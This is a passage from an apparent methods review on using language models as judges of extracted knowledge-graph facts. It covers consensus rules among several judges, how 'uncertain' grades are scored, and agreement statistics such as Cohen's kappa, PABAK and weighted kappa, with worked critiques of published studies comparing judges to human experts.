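### Withholding a verdict when three judges disagree

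*BLADE* (Shihab, Tamanna and colleagues, 2026) sets a formal rule for disagreement between judges. The paper describes a system that predicts facts missing from a knowledge graph, and it uses GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Sonnet 5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro to judge the predictions. None of the three is related to the Llama model that helped train the system. All three read the same descriptions of the two entities and the relation, up to three archived excerpts, and the date for which the fact should hold. They can't search the web or see each other's answers.

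Each judge answers true, false or uncertain, gives a confidence from 0 to 1 and cites its evidence. "Uncertain" covers evidence that is missing, ambiguous, merely related or from the wrong time. The main rule accepts a verdict only if all of these hold:

1. All three judges answer true, or all three answer false.
2. Each has a confidence of at least 0.80.
3. Each cites some of the supplied evidence.

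A looser rule also accepts a verdict when two judges agree and the third is uncertain, if their average confidence is at least 0.75. If one judge answers true and another answers false, both rules withhold the verdict. Shihab and colleagues decided against using a fourth model to break ties because it would hide the uncertainty without resolving it.

They first tested the judges on 20,622 facts from CoDEx-M, a benchmark with known labels, half of them true and half false:

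| Judge or rule | Facts with a verdict | Accuracy of those verdicts |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 92.0% | 88.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 94.0% | 89.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 90.0% | 87.2% |
| Looser rule | 91.5% | 91.4% |
| Main rule | 66.8% | 94.7% |

Fleiss' kappa, which measures agreement among several raters beyond chance, was 0.690 for the three judges. It does not measure accuracy, since the judges can agree on a wrong answer. About 5% of the verdicts under the main rule were wrong. If judges with these error rates erred independently, only about 0.2% of unanimous verdicts would be wrong. But all three read the same excerpts, so a misleading excerpt could have misled them all.

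The main rule is about five to seven points more accurate than a single judge, but it leaves a third of the facts without a verdict. The looser rule gains two to four points and leaves only slightly more facts without a verdict than a single judge does. Which rule is better depends on what happens to the facts without a verdict.

These results deserve some caution because the published counts look as if they were calculated from rounded percentages. GPT-5.6 Sol was uncertain about exactly 825 true facts and 825 false ones. The other two judges and both rules also have equal counts of uncertain true and false facts, which would be a remarkable coincidence in real data.

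The main rule produced a verdict for 2,216 of 4,000 predicted facts with no known labels, and 354 of those verdicts were "true". The looser rule produced verdicts for 3,388. In total, this took about 80,000 calls to the judges and cost between $500 and $1,500. Shihab and colleagues state that the resulting labels are a consensus of language models, not human-verified truth.

### LLMpedia and the rule about silence

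LLMpedia is a collection of about 1.3 million encyclopedia articles that language models wrote from memory, most of them by GPT-5 mini. The judge, GPT-4.1 nano, draws up to ten claims from an article and compares them with the Wikipedia article on the same subject. The judge is a different model from GPT-5 mini, but both come from OpenAI, so it is a hold-out only in a weak sense.

The judge grades each claim as supported, refuted or insufficient. A claim does not count as refuted just because the evidence does not mention it. A program also enforces this rule by changing a "refuted" verdict to "insufficient" if the judge's explanation contains a phrase such as "does not mention". It changed 2.3% of the refuted verdicts.

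Saeed and Razniewski randomly sampled 1,000 of GPT-5 mini's articles and found that Wikipedia covered 567 of the subjects. For those subjects, 68.4% of claims were true, 1.2% were false and 30.5% were unverifiable. With only two grades, the false and unverifiable claims would have been combined as "unsupported", at nearly 32%, and readers could easily have taken them all for errors.

It is less clear what the 30.5% consists of. The articles start with one about the engineer Vannevar Bush and follow links to new subjects. The share of unverifiable claims was 4% one link away and 43% six links away, where the subjects are more obscure. The false share never exceeded 2%. Saeed and Razniewski conclude that the model is not producing more falsehoods about obscure subjects and that the evaluation can't cover the model's knowledge. The figures don't establish this. Wikipedia is unlikely to confirm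 or contradict an invented detail about a minor figure, so the unverifiable claims could include many falsehoods. They could also include facts that Wikipedia states on another page, because the judge is given only the article about the subject.

A human annotator checked 99 verdicts based on Wikipedia, 33 from each grade, and 30 based on other websites, ten from each grade. The annotator agreed with the judge this often:

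| Evidence | "Supported" | "Refuted" | "Insufficient" | All verdicts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia (99 verdicts) | 87.9% | 81.8% | 93.9% | 87.9% |
| Other websites (30 verdicts) | 93.3% | 70.0% | 90.0% | 84.4% |

Results were worst for "refuted" because, according to the paper, people and the judge most often disagree about whether evidence contradicts a claim or just fails to mention it. So the distinction is difficult even with an explicit rule and worked examples.

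The annotator saw the judge's verdict before agreeing or disagreeing, which probably raised the agreement, since people may go along with a verdict in doubtful cases. Some of the paper's numbers also can't be right. Agreement on ten verdicts can't be 93.3%. In the Wikipedia sample, 81.8% agreement on 33 refuted verdicts means the annotator upheld 27 of them, but the paper's totals show the annotator grading only 24 claims as refuted.

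Saeed and Razniewski argue that the judge's errors largely cancel out, since the annotator considered 37 of the 99 claims supported and the judge 33. But this applies to a sample with equal numbers of each of the judge's grades. In the articles, supported claims outnumber refuted ones by more than fifty to one, so correcting the refuted verdicts would add very little to the supported total. If the annotator would agree with 87.9% of all the supported verdicts, as in the sample, the share of true claims falls from 68.4% to about 60%. Even if every overturned verdict in the other two grades should have been "supported", the share reaches only 62%.

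### How well the middle grade holds up

Zhang and colleagues offer a better test of a middle grade, because their annotators didn't see the judge's verdicts. The researchers had 14 language models answer 222 questions about guidelines on heart disease and diabetes, with a word-for-word quote from the guidelines after each claim. DeepSeek-V4-Flash then judged whether the quotes fully supported the claim, partially supported it, didn't support it or contradicted it.

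Two of the paper's authors independently labelled 70 pairs of claims and quotes. Both agreed with all 30 of the judge's "full" verdicts. Of its 30 "partial" verdicts, one annotator upheld 26 and the other 25, and both considered the rest fully supported. Of the ten verdicts in the lowest two grades, one upheld eight and the other seven. The middle grade was therefore somewhat less reliable than the top one, but still fairly reliable. In every disagreement, the annotators gave a higher grade than the judge.

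*Auditing the Reliability of Multimodal Generative Search* (2026) found GPT-5.2 similarly strict. One annotator labelled 102 claims, and GPT-5.2 flagged 12 that the annotator considered supported. The paper interprets these as borderline claims that GPT-5.2 labelled "overstated" but the annotator accepted.

The boundary between full and partial support varies with the judge. Zhang and colleagues gave the same claims and quotes to two more models. Of 612 claims by Gemini 3.8 Flash, DeepSeek-V4-Flash rated 450 (74%) as fully supported, GPT-5 mini 414 (68%) and Grok 4.3 328 (54%). A score that depends on this boundary is therefore comparable only with scores from the same judge and prompt.

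A claim can also get a "partial" verdict because the quote leaves out evidence that appears elsewhere in the source. In one example, Claude Opus 5 wrote that a patient should hear about taking low-dose aspirin from 12 weeks of pregnancy, and the quote supported everything except the 12 weeks. Zhang and colleagues took 345 of Opus 5's claims that added details missing from the quote and had DeepSeek-V4-Flash search the guideline sections Opus 5 had read, which found the missing evidence for 316 of them. It therefore makes sense to show the judge the text around the quote before treating a partly supported triple as faulty.

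### Counting the uncertain facts

Suppose that a judge grades 1,000 triples and finds 700 correct, 200 uncertain and 100 incorrect. There are three common ways to turn these counts into a score:

| Treatment of "uncertain" | Calculation | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Count it as incorrect | 700 / 1,000 | 70% |
| Leave it out | 700 / (700 + 100) | 87.5% |
| Allow for both possibilities | 700 / 1,000 to (700 + 200) / 1,000 | 70–90% |

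The 70% is the share of triples that the judge could confirm. Dimino and colleagues' rule and VeriScore both produce this kind of score. The figure is reasonable for someone who will use only confirmed facts, but using it as an estimate of precision assumes that all 200 uncertain triples are false.

Leaving out the uncertain triples assumes that they are correct as often as the others, so that 175 of the 200 are true. This is often too optimistic, since a triple may be uncertain because it is vaguely worded or goes beyond the text. But if the uncertain triples are mostly obscure facts that the search missed, they could be about as accurate as the rest. LLMpedia reports a "precision" that leaves out unverifiable claims, which is 97.1% for the same articles in which 68.4% of claims were true.

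The range makes no assumption about the uncertain triples. Its width is the share of uncertain verdicts, here 20 points, so it is very wide when the judge is often uncertain. Under BLADE's main rule, 16% of the 4,000 predicted facts were true if we leave out those without a verdict, and the range runs from 9% to 53%.

How a middle grade is counted can also change how models compare. Zhang and colleagues report both a strict score, which counts only full support, and a lenient one, which also counts partial support. Gemini 3.8 Flash has a strict score of 73.5% and Claude Opus 5 has 37.8%, but their lenient scores are nearly equal, at 99.8% and 99.7%.

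A report on extracted facts should give the number of correct, uncertain and incorrect verdicts and, ideally, the causes of the uncertain ones, because a single percentage can hide these differences. For example, a judge might mark 700 of 1,000 triples correct, 200 uncertain and 100 incorrect. If 150 of the uncertain triples lack evidence and 50 overstate it, a better search could settle many of the 150, while the 50 need rewording. The share of true triples is between 70% and 90%, depending on how many uncertain ones are true, but only if the judge's other 800 verdicts are right. If 50 of the "correct" triples are false and so are all 100 "incorrect" ones, the true range is 65–85%.

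## How agreement between a judge and human experts is measured

Researchers usually check a judge's verdicts by having experts label some of the same facts. Xie and colleagues did this in their study of abstracts on immune-checkpoint drugs, which are cancer treatments such as nivolumab. Two experts and a judge, DeepSeek-V3 (an older model, from late 2024), graded 51 triples as correct or incorrect. All three used the same written rubric, judging whether the cited sentence supported the triple. The experts could see which model had extracted each triple, but not the judge's verdicts.

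The experts settled their own four disagreements first. Their final labels then compared with the judge's verdicts like this:

| | Experts: correct | Experts: incorrect | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge: correct | 30 | 0 | 30 |
| Judge: incorrect | 18 | 3 | 21 |
| Total | 48 | 3 | 51 |

All the common agreement statistics for two grades come from these four counts.

### Observed agreement, sensitivity and specificity

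Observed agreement is the share of triples on which the judge and the experts give the same grade. Sensitivity and specificity split this into two parts, one for the triples that the experts consider correct and one for those they consider incorrect:

$$\text{observed agreement} = \frac{30 + 3}{51} = 0.65$$

$$\text{sensitivity} = \frac{30}{30 + 18} = 0.63 \qquad \text{specificity} = \frac{3}{3 + 0} = 1.00$$

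The judge was stricter than the experts. It rejected 18 triples that they accepted and accepted none that they rejected. The precision of these triples was 59% according to the judge and 94% according to the experts. Deleting every triple that the judge rejected would remove 18 correct ones along with three wrong ones.

A strict judge can still be useful for comparing extractors if it is equally strict with all of them, but this one doesn't seem to have been. Its precision figure was 21 points below the experts' for Kimi and 44 points below for GLM. As a result, the judge ranked Kimi above GLM, the reverse of the experts' order. Each extractor had about a dozen judged triples, so either order could be due to chance.

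The perfect specificity means very little because it comes from only three wrong triples. A judge that accepts half of all wrong triples would still reject all three one time in eight. The 95% confidence interval runs from 44% to 100%, calculated with the Wilson method that Xie and colleagues use for their other percentages. They acknowledge that the judge's tendency to accept errors is "essentially untestable here".

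They also suggest reading the judge's precision figure as a lower bound. That is reasonable for this sample, in which nearly every triple is correct, but it may not hold for a worse one. If half the triples in a collection are wrong, and a judge accepts 63% of the correct ones and half of the wrong ones, it accepts about 56% of the collection, which is more than the 50% that are correct.

Measuring specificity properly takes many more wrong triples. If the true figure is around 80%, about 60 wrong triples would be enough to estimate it to within ten points either way. The two experts later labelled another 100 triples and both accepted 90. Together with the 48 correct triples from the first set, that makes 138 correct out of 151, or 91%. At that rate, a random sample would need about 700 triples to contain 60 wrong ones. Making wrong triples on purpose, for example by swapping subjects and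 objects, takes less work, but a judge may find these easier to spot than an extractor's natural mistakes.

The 100 extra triples included four that both experts rejected and six on which they disagreed. Xie and colleagues didn't run the judge on them, although this would have taken very little compute and at least doubled the number of wrong triples in the comparison.

### Cohen's kappa

Observed agreement can be high by luck. The experts accepted 94% of the triples, so a judge that accepted 59% of them at random, without reading any, would still agree with the experts 58% of the time. Cohen's kappa measures how much better than this the judge does:

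$$\kappa = \frac{P_o - P_e}{1 - P_e}$$

Here $P_o$ is the observed agreement and $P_e$ is the agreement expected by chance. To get $P_e$, we multiply the two acceptance rates, multiply the two rejection rates, and add the results:

$$P_e = \frac{30}{51} \times \frac{48}{51} + \frac{21}{51} \times \frac{3}{51} = 0.554 + 0.024 = 0.578$$

$$\kappa = \frac{0.647 - 0.578}{1 - 0.578} = 0.16$$

DeepSeek-V3 therefore achieved 16% of the possible improvement over chance. A judge that accepted everything would agree with the experts on 48 of the 51 triples, or 94%, but its kappa would be 0. DeepSeek-V3 correctly ranks above that judge on kappa, even though its observed agreement is far lower.

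Many papers describe kappa in words using a scale that Landis and Koch published in 1977. Values up to 0.20 are "slight", up to 0.40 "fair", up to 0.60 "moderate", up to 0.80 "substantial", and above that "almost perfect". These cut-offs are conventions and aren't based on how much error a particular use can tolerate or how common wrong facts are in the sample, which can matter a great deal.

### Low kappa despite high agreement

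For example, the experts agreed with each other on 47 of the 51 triples (92%) under the written rubric, but their kappa was only 0.29, which is "fair" on the Landis and Koch scale.

The published results imply that both experts accepted 46 triples, both rejected one, and each accepted two that the other rejected. Each expert therefore accepted 48 of the 51. Two people who accepted that many triples at random would agree 89% of the time. The experts agreed 92% of the time, which is about three points above chance out of a possible 11.

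Statisticians call this the kappa paradox. When nearly all the labels are the same, chance agreement is so high that a few disagreements can lower kappa sharply. Kappa also depends heavily on a handful of items. If the experts had both accepted the one triple that they both rejected, their agreement would still be 92%, but their kappa would fall from 0.29 to −0.04. If they had instead both rejected one more triple, it would rise to 0.46.

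Extracted facts are particularly prone to this, because a good extractor produces mostly correct ones. A common remedy is the prevalence-adjusted, bias-adjusted kappa, or PABAK, which sets chance agreement to 50% whatever the raters' actual acceptance rates. For two grades, it has a simple formula:

$$\text{PABAK} = 2P_o - 1$$

The experts' PABAK is 2 × 0.92 − 1 = 0.84, which is what their ordinary kappa would be if they had agreed on 92% of a sample with equal numbers of correct and incorrect triples. This removes the paradox, but it also removes the protection against judges that accept everything:

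| Comparison | Agreement | Kappa | PABAK |
|---|---|---|---|
| The two experts, first 51 triples, with rubric | 92% | 0.29 | 0.84 |
| The two experts, 100 new triples | 94% | 0.54 | 0.88 |
| DeepSeek-V3 and the experts' final labels | 65% | 0.16 | 0.29 |
| A judge that accepts everything and the experts' final labels | 94% | 0.00 | 0.88 |

The judge that accepts everything scores as high on PABAK as one expert does when compared with the other. PABAK is observed agreement on a different scale, so it does not distinguish a careful judge from an inattentive one when nearly all the facts are correct. Xie and colleagues recommend reading kappa, PABAK and observed agreement together. The four counts are even more useful, because all three statistics, as well as sensitivity and specificity, can be calculated from them.

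### Weighted kappa and the choice of scale

With three or more grades, some disagreements are worse than others. An expert who calls a triple correct is closer to a judge that calls it uncertain than to one that calls it incorrect. Ordinary kappa counts both as complete disagreements, while weighted kappa gives larger ones a larger penalty:

$$\kappa_w = 1 - \frac{\sum_{i,j} (i-j)^2\, O_{ij}}{\sum_{i,j} (i-j)^2\, E_{ij}}$$

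Quadratic-weighted kappa measures agreement on grades that are numbered in order, for example 0 for incorrect, 1 for uncertain and 2 for correct. $O_{ij}$ is the share of facts to which the judge gives grade $i$ and the expert gives grade $j$, and $E_{ij}$ is the share we would expect by chance. Each disagreement is weighted by the squared distance between the two grades, so confusing correct with incorrect counts four times as much as confusing either with uncertain.

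Here is an invented sample of 100 triples:

| | Expert: correct | Expert: uncertain | Expert: incorrect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge: correct | 50 | 5 | 0 |
| Judge: uncertain | 15 | 10 | 5 |
| Judge: incorrect | 0 | 5 | 10 |

The judge and the expert agree on 70 of the 100 triples. Ordinary kappa is 0.46, but quadratic-weighted kappa is 0.73 because all 30 disagreements are only one grade apart. On the Landis and Koch scale, the same verdicts therefore count as "moderate" agreement under ordinary kappa and "substantial" agreement under weighted kappa.

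The weighting also treats "uncertain" as halfway between the other two grades. This makes sense if "uncertain" means that the passage supports part of the triple, but less sense if the passage doesn't mention the triple at all, since it then gives no evidence either way.

Ro and Abbasi-Asl (2026), in *RECITE*, found an even larger gap between two scales. They had language models revise the rules on who can join a clinical trial, using evidence from the trial's documents. GPT-4o, a 2024 model, then compared each revision with the one the trial adopted. It scored the match from 0 (no overlap) to 4 (fully equivalent) and judged, yes or no, whether the revision was acceptable. Ten experts rated 160 revisions, which gave 200 pairs of human and model ratings.

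On the five-point scale, quadratic-weighted kappa was 0.694 ± 0.096, within the range for pairs of human experts (0.531 to 0.823). On the yes-or-no question, kappa was only 0.292 ± 0.286. Ro and Abbasi-Asl attribute the lower value to the binary scale, which discards information about partial agreement, and they use the five-point score as their main measure.

Another possible reason is that the judge and the experts used different thresholds for "acceptable". The judge gave 75% of GPT-4o's revisions a score of at least 3, meaning "largely equivalent", and 25% a score of 4, but rated only 20% acceptable. Its threshold was therefore close to a score of 4, and an expert who would accept a 3 would often disagree with it. On the five-point scale, confusing a 3 with a 4 lowers agreement very little.

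Someone cleaning a database has to keep or delete each triple, so agreement on that decision matters more than agreement on a finer scale, even when the finer scale gives the better score. A judge with a weighted kappa of 0.7 on the finer scale may still be unreliable at the boundary between keeping and deleting.

### What it means to match experts who disagree

With the written rubric, the experts' agreement on the 51 triples rose from 55% to 92%, and their kappa from 0.05 to 0.29. Some of the improvement could have come from familiarity, since they had already seen the triples once. But they also agreed on 94 of the 100 new triples, which had played no part in writing the rubric, so the rubric seems to explain most of the improvement.

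The judge's 65% agreement with the experts' final labels is higher than the experts' 55% agreement with each other in the first round, but far below their later 92% and 94%. If Xie and colleagues had stopped after the first round, they could have concluded that the judge was about as good as a human expert.

Agreement between experts is a useful benchmark for the judge. People often call it a ceiling, but a judge can exceed it. Suppose that two experts each label 90% of triples correctly and make their mistakes independently. They will agree with each other on 82% of triples (81% where both are right and 1% where both are wrong), while a perfect judge will agree with each of them on 90%. Agreement above the human level may mean that the judge is more accurate than a single expert, or that it shares the experts' mistakes.

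Han, Titericz and colleagues (2025), in *Judge's Verdict*, built a test around this benchmark. They collected 1,994 answers to questions and had three experts score each one 0, 0.5 or 1 against a reference answer. The average kappa between two experts was 0.801. Han and colleagues then gave the same task to 54 language models.

In the first of the test's two stages, a model must reach a correlation of at least 0.80 with the average human score, and 36 of the 54 models did. A model can pass this stage without giving the same scores as the humans, because correlation only measures whether the two sets of scores rise and fall together. In the paper's illustration, a judge that scores everything 0.3 points too low has a correlation of 0.95 and a kappa of 0.45.

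The second stage compares the model's average kappa with that of the human experts:

$$z = \frac{\kappa_{\text{model}} - \mu_{\text{human}}}{\sigma_{\text{human}}}$$

Here $\mu_{\text{human}}$ and $\sigma_{\text{human}}$ are the mean and standard deviation of kappa between human experts. The paper calls a model "human-like" if $z$ is between −1 and 1, and 23 models met this criterion, including GPT-4.5 and Claude Sonnet 4. It calls another four models, including Gemma 3 27B, "super-consistent" because they scored above 1. GPT-5-chat fell outside the human range, with a kappa of 0.720.

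A "super-consistent" model agrees with the experts more than they agree with each other. The name is slightly misleading, since the test doesn't measure whether a model gives the same verdict twice. Han, Titericz and colleagues point out that such a model might be more reliable than a single person or might be missing subtleties on which people reasonably differ, and that their test doesn't show which.

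The differences are also tiny. One of the four super-consistent models had a kappa of 0.804, only 0.003 above the human average. The standard deviation is an unreliable unit of measurement because it comes from just three pairs of experts. Some of the published $z$ values also don't fit the formula. GPT-4.1 has a kappa of 0.792, below the human average of 0.801, but its $z$ is positive. According to the paper, the human average changes with the model in the group, but its formula for that average uses only the human experts.

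The judges in this test also had a reference answer, which is usually easier to check against than a source passage. A model that scores within the human range on this test may therefore fall outside it when judging triples.

### Replacing one of the annotators

A more formal approach is to ask whether the judge could take the place of one of the human annotators. Calderon, Reichart and Dror (2025), in *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge*, developed a statistical test for this. It needs at least three people who label the same items, and 50 to 100 items are usually enough. With only two people, the test would just show which of them the judge resembles more. It works as follows:

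1. Leave out one annotator. For each item, check whether the judge or the omitted annotator agrees better with the remaining ones.
2. Calculate the share of items on which the judge does at least as well as the omitted annotator, and the share on which the annotator does at least as well as the judge. Ties count for both.
3. Test whether the judge's share is significantly higher than the annotator's share minus an allowance.
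4. Repeat this for every annotator, with a correction for running several tests. The judge passes if it wins against at least half of them.

The allowance in step 3 is there because a judge is cheaper than a person. Calderon and colleagues suggest 0.1 for crowdworkers, 0.15 for trained annotators and 0.2 for experts, whose time costs the most. A judge can therefore be up to 20 points behind an expert and still pass. Passing doesn't show that the judge is as accurate as the experts, though the trade-off may be sensible.

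Like PABAK, the basic test has trouble with lopsided labels. In one of its datasets, people rated whether summaries were consistent with the original text, and they gave 89% of the summaries the top score. A judge that always gives the top score would tie with the annotators on nearly every item and pass. Mistral 7B, a small 2024 model, passed the test for consistency ratings and was the only model tested that gave the top score about as often as people did. The others gave the top score only about 30% of the time.

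Calderon and colleagues adjust for this by giving more weight to items with rare labels, so that correct and incorrect facts have equal total weight. With 48 correct triples and three incorrect ones, each incorrect triple counts 16 times as much as a correct one. But by the paper's formula, the 51 triples then carry only as much information as about 11 equally weighted ones. The paper recommends at least 30, so a researcher still has to find more incorrect triples.

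The test also has a version for projects with only one expert. The expert and several non-experts label the same sample, and the test compares how closely the judge and the non-experts match the expert. For medical triples, an oncologist could label 100 of them and a few students could label the same 100.

*AltRA-Test* (Omar, Dror and colleagues, 2026) removes the requirement that the same people label every item, which large projects often can't meet. The test draws three human labels for each item, replaces one with the judge's, and compares agreement before and after the replacement. It repeats this on many random resamples of the items. It measures agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, a statistic similar to kappa that works with more than two raters. The judge passes if the replacement reduces agreement by no more than a tenth of the distance between human agreement and 1. For example,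 if human agreement is 0.54, agreement after the replacement must be at least about 0.49.

Omar and colleagues tested 18 models on 20 datasets. With one standard prompt, 71 of 201 model-dataset combinations (35%) passed. With the best prompt for each combination, 47% passed. Gemini 3.1 Pro passed on 16 of its 20 datasets and GPT-5.6 Terra on 8 of 17. The task mattered most: every model passed on a set of restaurant reviews, but none passed on a dataset about loneliness, even though human agreement on it was 0.90.

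A pass does seem to indicate accuracy. For one set of images with known correct labels, nine combinations of model and prompt were at least as accurate as people, and eight of them passed. None of the 36 less accurate combinations passed.

None of the 20 datasets consists of extracted facts. The closest is probably ChaosNLI, in which people decide whether one sentence follows from another, much as in a support check. Agreement among three people was only 0.28, and replacing one of them with Gemini 3.1 Pro raised it to 0.31.

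The test also requires some agreement among the human experts. In simulations, a judge that answered at random began to pass when human agreement, measured by alpha, fell below 0.1, so Omar and colleagues recommend using the test only when alpha is at least 0.2. The first round of labelling in the immune-checkpoint study, with a kappa of 0.05, would not have qualified. But the kappa paradox also affects alpha, because alpha corrects for chance too. Experts who agree on more than 90% of the triples could miss the threshold just because so few of the triples are wrong.

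### Facts with more than one defensible grade

All these measures assume that each rater gives one grade that reflects a definite judgment, but some facts are debatable. For example, an expert may think that "correct" and "incorrect" are both reasonable grades for (nivolumab, prolongs, survival) when the source has "may prolong survival" in some patients. The choice then depends on the expert's habits as much as on the triple.

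Agreement with an expert can make a worse judge look better. Suppose there are 100 triples, of which 80 are clear and 20 are debatable, and the expert accepts all the debatable ones. Judge A understands every triple exactly as the expert does but rejects the debatable ones when it has to choose, so it agrees with the expert on 80. Judge B misreads ten of the clear triples but accepts all the debatable ones, so it agrees on 90 and ranks above Judge A.

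Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues (2025), in *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy*, studied this problem in 11 rating tasks with nine commercial models. They compared the usual method, in which raters must pick one answer, with one in which raters select every answer they consider reasonable. Judges selected with the usual method sometimes performed up to 31% worse than those selected when raters could choose several answers.

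An earlier version, *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems in the Absence of Gold Labels* (2025), explains why this is hard to fix afterwards. If raters can give only one answer, their ratings don't show which other answers they would have accepted, however careful they are, and no calculation can recover that information. For a yes-or-no question, the solution is to add "maybe" and tell raters to use it whenever both answers are reasonable. In the paper's simulations, one rating per item with this option was as useful for choosing a judge as three ratings without it.

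The "uncertain" grade can serve this purpose for extracted facts, but only if the instructions allow it for debatable facts and both the experts and the judge follow them.

The immune-checkpoint study used only two grades, so we can't tell how many of the judge's 18 extra rejections were misreadings and how many were strict but defensible decisions. Many of the triples were probably debatable, since the experts disagreed on 23 of the 51 in their first round, before they had a rubric. Comparing the judge's rejections with those of the stricter expert in that round could help explain the extra rejections. If both rejected mostly the same triples, a clearer rubric might fix much of the problem. Otherwise, the study would probably need a better judge.

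## What comparisons with human assessors have found

### Triples from climate papers

One of the larger comparisons on ordinary triples comes from the climate-science graph. Acharya and colleagues sampled 1,000 triples from the output of their extractor, Gemini 2.5 Pro, before filtering. Gemini 2.5 Flash and three human annotators then judged whether the paragraph the extractor had cited for each triple supported it.

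The annotators all had PhDs in closely related fields, and the researchers hired them through an online platform for professional services. The researchers wrote instructions that required no knowledge of climate science beyond the definitions of the entity and relation types, and told the annotators not to infer anything that the text left out. The study therefore compares the judge with careful readers and doesn't test whether climate modellers would consider the triples true.

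| Comparison | Agreement | Kappa |
|---|---|---|
| Two annotators | 94.6–96.0% | 0.616–0.689 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash and one annotator | 95.0–96.2% | 0.640–0.700 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash and the majority of annotators | 97.7% | 0.798 |

Gemini agreed with each annotator about as well as the annotators agreed with each other. Its higher agreement with the majority doesn't mean that it outperformed them, because a majority vote removes some of each person's mistakes. When three people vote on two grades, every split vote has exactly one dissenter, so we can work out from the pairwise figures how often each annotator dissented. They sided with the majority on 97.1%, 97.5% and 98.5% of the triples, and Gemini's 97.7% falls within that range. (The annotators have a slight advantage here, since their own votes help decide the majority.)

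The sample also contains enough wrong triples to put rough bounds on Gemini's specificity. The last row of the table implies that Gemini and the majority agreed in rejecting about 49 triples and disagreed on 23. If all 23 were wrong triples that Gemini accepted, it rejected 49 of 72 wrong triples, a specificity of 68%. If all 23 were correct triples that it rejected, its specificity was 100%, and it still accepted more than 97% of the correct triples. This range is wide, but the range from the immune-checkpoint study was even wider because that study had only three wrong triples.

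### Ratings on a five-point scale

Two studies that used ratings instead of yes or no found much weaker agreement. *Leveraging Large Language Models for Semantic Evaluation of RDF Triples*, by Regino, Zagatti and colleagues, tested judges on 300 Portuguese sentences about products on Brazilian shopping sites, each paired with a triple that a program had extracted from it. (RDF is a standard format for triples.) Ten people with some experience of knowledge graphs rated the subject, the relation, the object and the whole triple from 1 to 5. Six models did the same, with and without two worked examples in the prompt, for 12 set-ups in total.

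The models gave slightly lower scores than the people, 4.300 on average against 4.498. For whole triples, the Spearman correlation between each set-up's scores and the people's ranged from 0.057 to 0.491. This statistic is 1 if two raters put the items in the same order and 0 if their orders are unrelated. The best result came from Sabiá 3.1, a Brazilian model, with worked examples. For the relation alone, no set-up exceeded 0.244.

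It is hard to know how bad these correlations are. Each annotator rated a different 30 pairs, so the study could not measure agreement between people. A strict annotator would also lower the scores of 30 triples in a way no judge could predict. The average human score was 4.5 out of 5, so most triples must have scored close to the maximum, leaving few differences for a judge to reproduce. The models are also small or mid-sized, and four of the six (two versions each of Gemma 2 and Qwen 2.5) date from 2024.

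In the same study, DeepSeek R1, a much larger model, also rated the judges' written explanations. Its average scores were between 4.2 and 4.9 out of 5 for clarity and for consistency with the grades. But these scores did not correlate strongly with the human ratings, so a clear explanation isn't a sign that the grade is right.

The second study, *Comparison of Unsupervised Metrics for Evaluating Judicial Decision Extraction* (Litvak, Kostin and colleagues, 2025), does measure agreement between human assessors. It used Russian court decisions divided into seven parts, such as the plaintiff's claims, the applicable laws and the ruling. A lawyer with 20 years of experience, an engineer with legal training, a tax consultant and two legal experts rated how well each part had been extracted. The first three also co-wrote the paper. The five assessors gave 7,168 ratings, covering about half of the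 1,000 decisions, and were fairly consistent, with intraclass correlations of 0.70 to 0.86 (1 would be perfect consistency).

GPT-4.1 mini read the full decision and the extracted parts under similar instructions. Its scores correlated with the experts' at only 0.382. A program that compared word frequencies in the extracted text and the original reached 0.540, although the paper classes the word-frequency score as a measure of the whole decision and the judge's score as a measure of each part.

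The judge's main problem seems to be giving everything similar scores. On a scale from 0 to 1, the experts gave the extracted rulings an average of 0.95 and the applicable laws 0.65, while the judge, GPT-4.1 mini, gave them 0.87 and 0.83. Within any one part, the correlation between its scores and the experts' was at most about 0.29.

### Entity labels in Luxembourgish

A judge may also have to work in a language it saw little of in training. Plum, Bernardy and Ranasinghe (2026), in *Do LLMs Judge Distantly Supervised Named Entity Labels Well?*, built judgeWEL, a dataset for Luxembourgish, which has roughly 400,000 speakers. The facts here are labels that mark words as a person, organisation, place, date or other name. Software produced the labels, mostly from links in Wikipedia articles, and the judge was to keep a sentence only if every label was right and none was missing.

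Two student assistants, both native speakers, checked 500 sentences under the same instructions. They agreed on 414 of them (83%) and settled the rest by discussion. The judges agreed with these final decisions as follows:

| Judge | Sentences (of 500) | Agreement |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 and GPT-5 mini | 405 | 81% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 367 | 73% |
| Mistral Medium 3.1 | 362 | 72% |
| Command A | 349 | 70% |
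| Llama 3.3 8B | 236 | 47% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 177 | 35% |

GPT-5 and GPT-5 mini gave identical verdicts. Checking all 74,710 candidate sentences cost about $25 with GPT-5 mini and would have cost about $180 with GPT-5.

The published kappas, 0.62 for GPT-5 and 0.66 for the two students, seem to be PABAK values rather than ordinary kappas, so they probably aren't directly comparable with the similar kappas in the climate results. All seven values in the paper are within 0.01 of twice the observed agreement minus one, which is the formula for PABAK. PABAK equals ordinary kappa only if at least one rater accepts exactly half of the items, and the students approved just 182 of the 500 sentences. The ordinary kappas are probably a few hundredths lower. On PABAK, Gemini 2.5 Flash scores 0.90 to 0.92 with the individual climate annotators, far above GPT-5's 0.62.

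### Statements about hospital patients

The largest set of human verdicts comes from medicine. *VeriFact* (Chung, Swaminathan and colleagues, 2025) used two summaries of each of 100 patients' hospital stays, one written by a doctor and one by Llama 3.1 70B, a 2024 model. The researchers divided the summaries into 13,290 statements, some whole sentences and some short claims. Three clinicians from a group of 25 labelled each statement as supported by the patient's record, not supported, or not addressed. The labelling took 1,618 hours, or about two and a half minutes per label.

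The judge was again Llama 3.1 70B. A search program picked out the facts in the patient's record most relevant to a statement, and the judge compared the statement with them. One statement was that doctors had intubated a patient (inserted a breathing tube) because of worsening septic shock. According to the nursing notes, the intubation was for a procedure, so the judge labelled the statement as not supported.

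| Statements | Agreement between clinicians |
|---|---|
| Claims from model-written summaries | 88.5% |
| Sentences from model-written summaries | 84.7% |
| Claims from doctor-written summaries | 73.3% |
| Sentences from doctor-written summaries | 66.6% |

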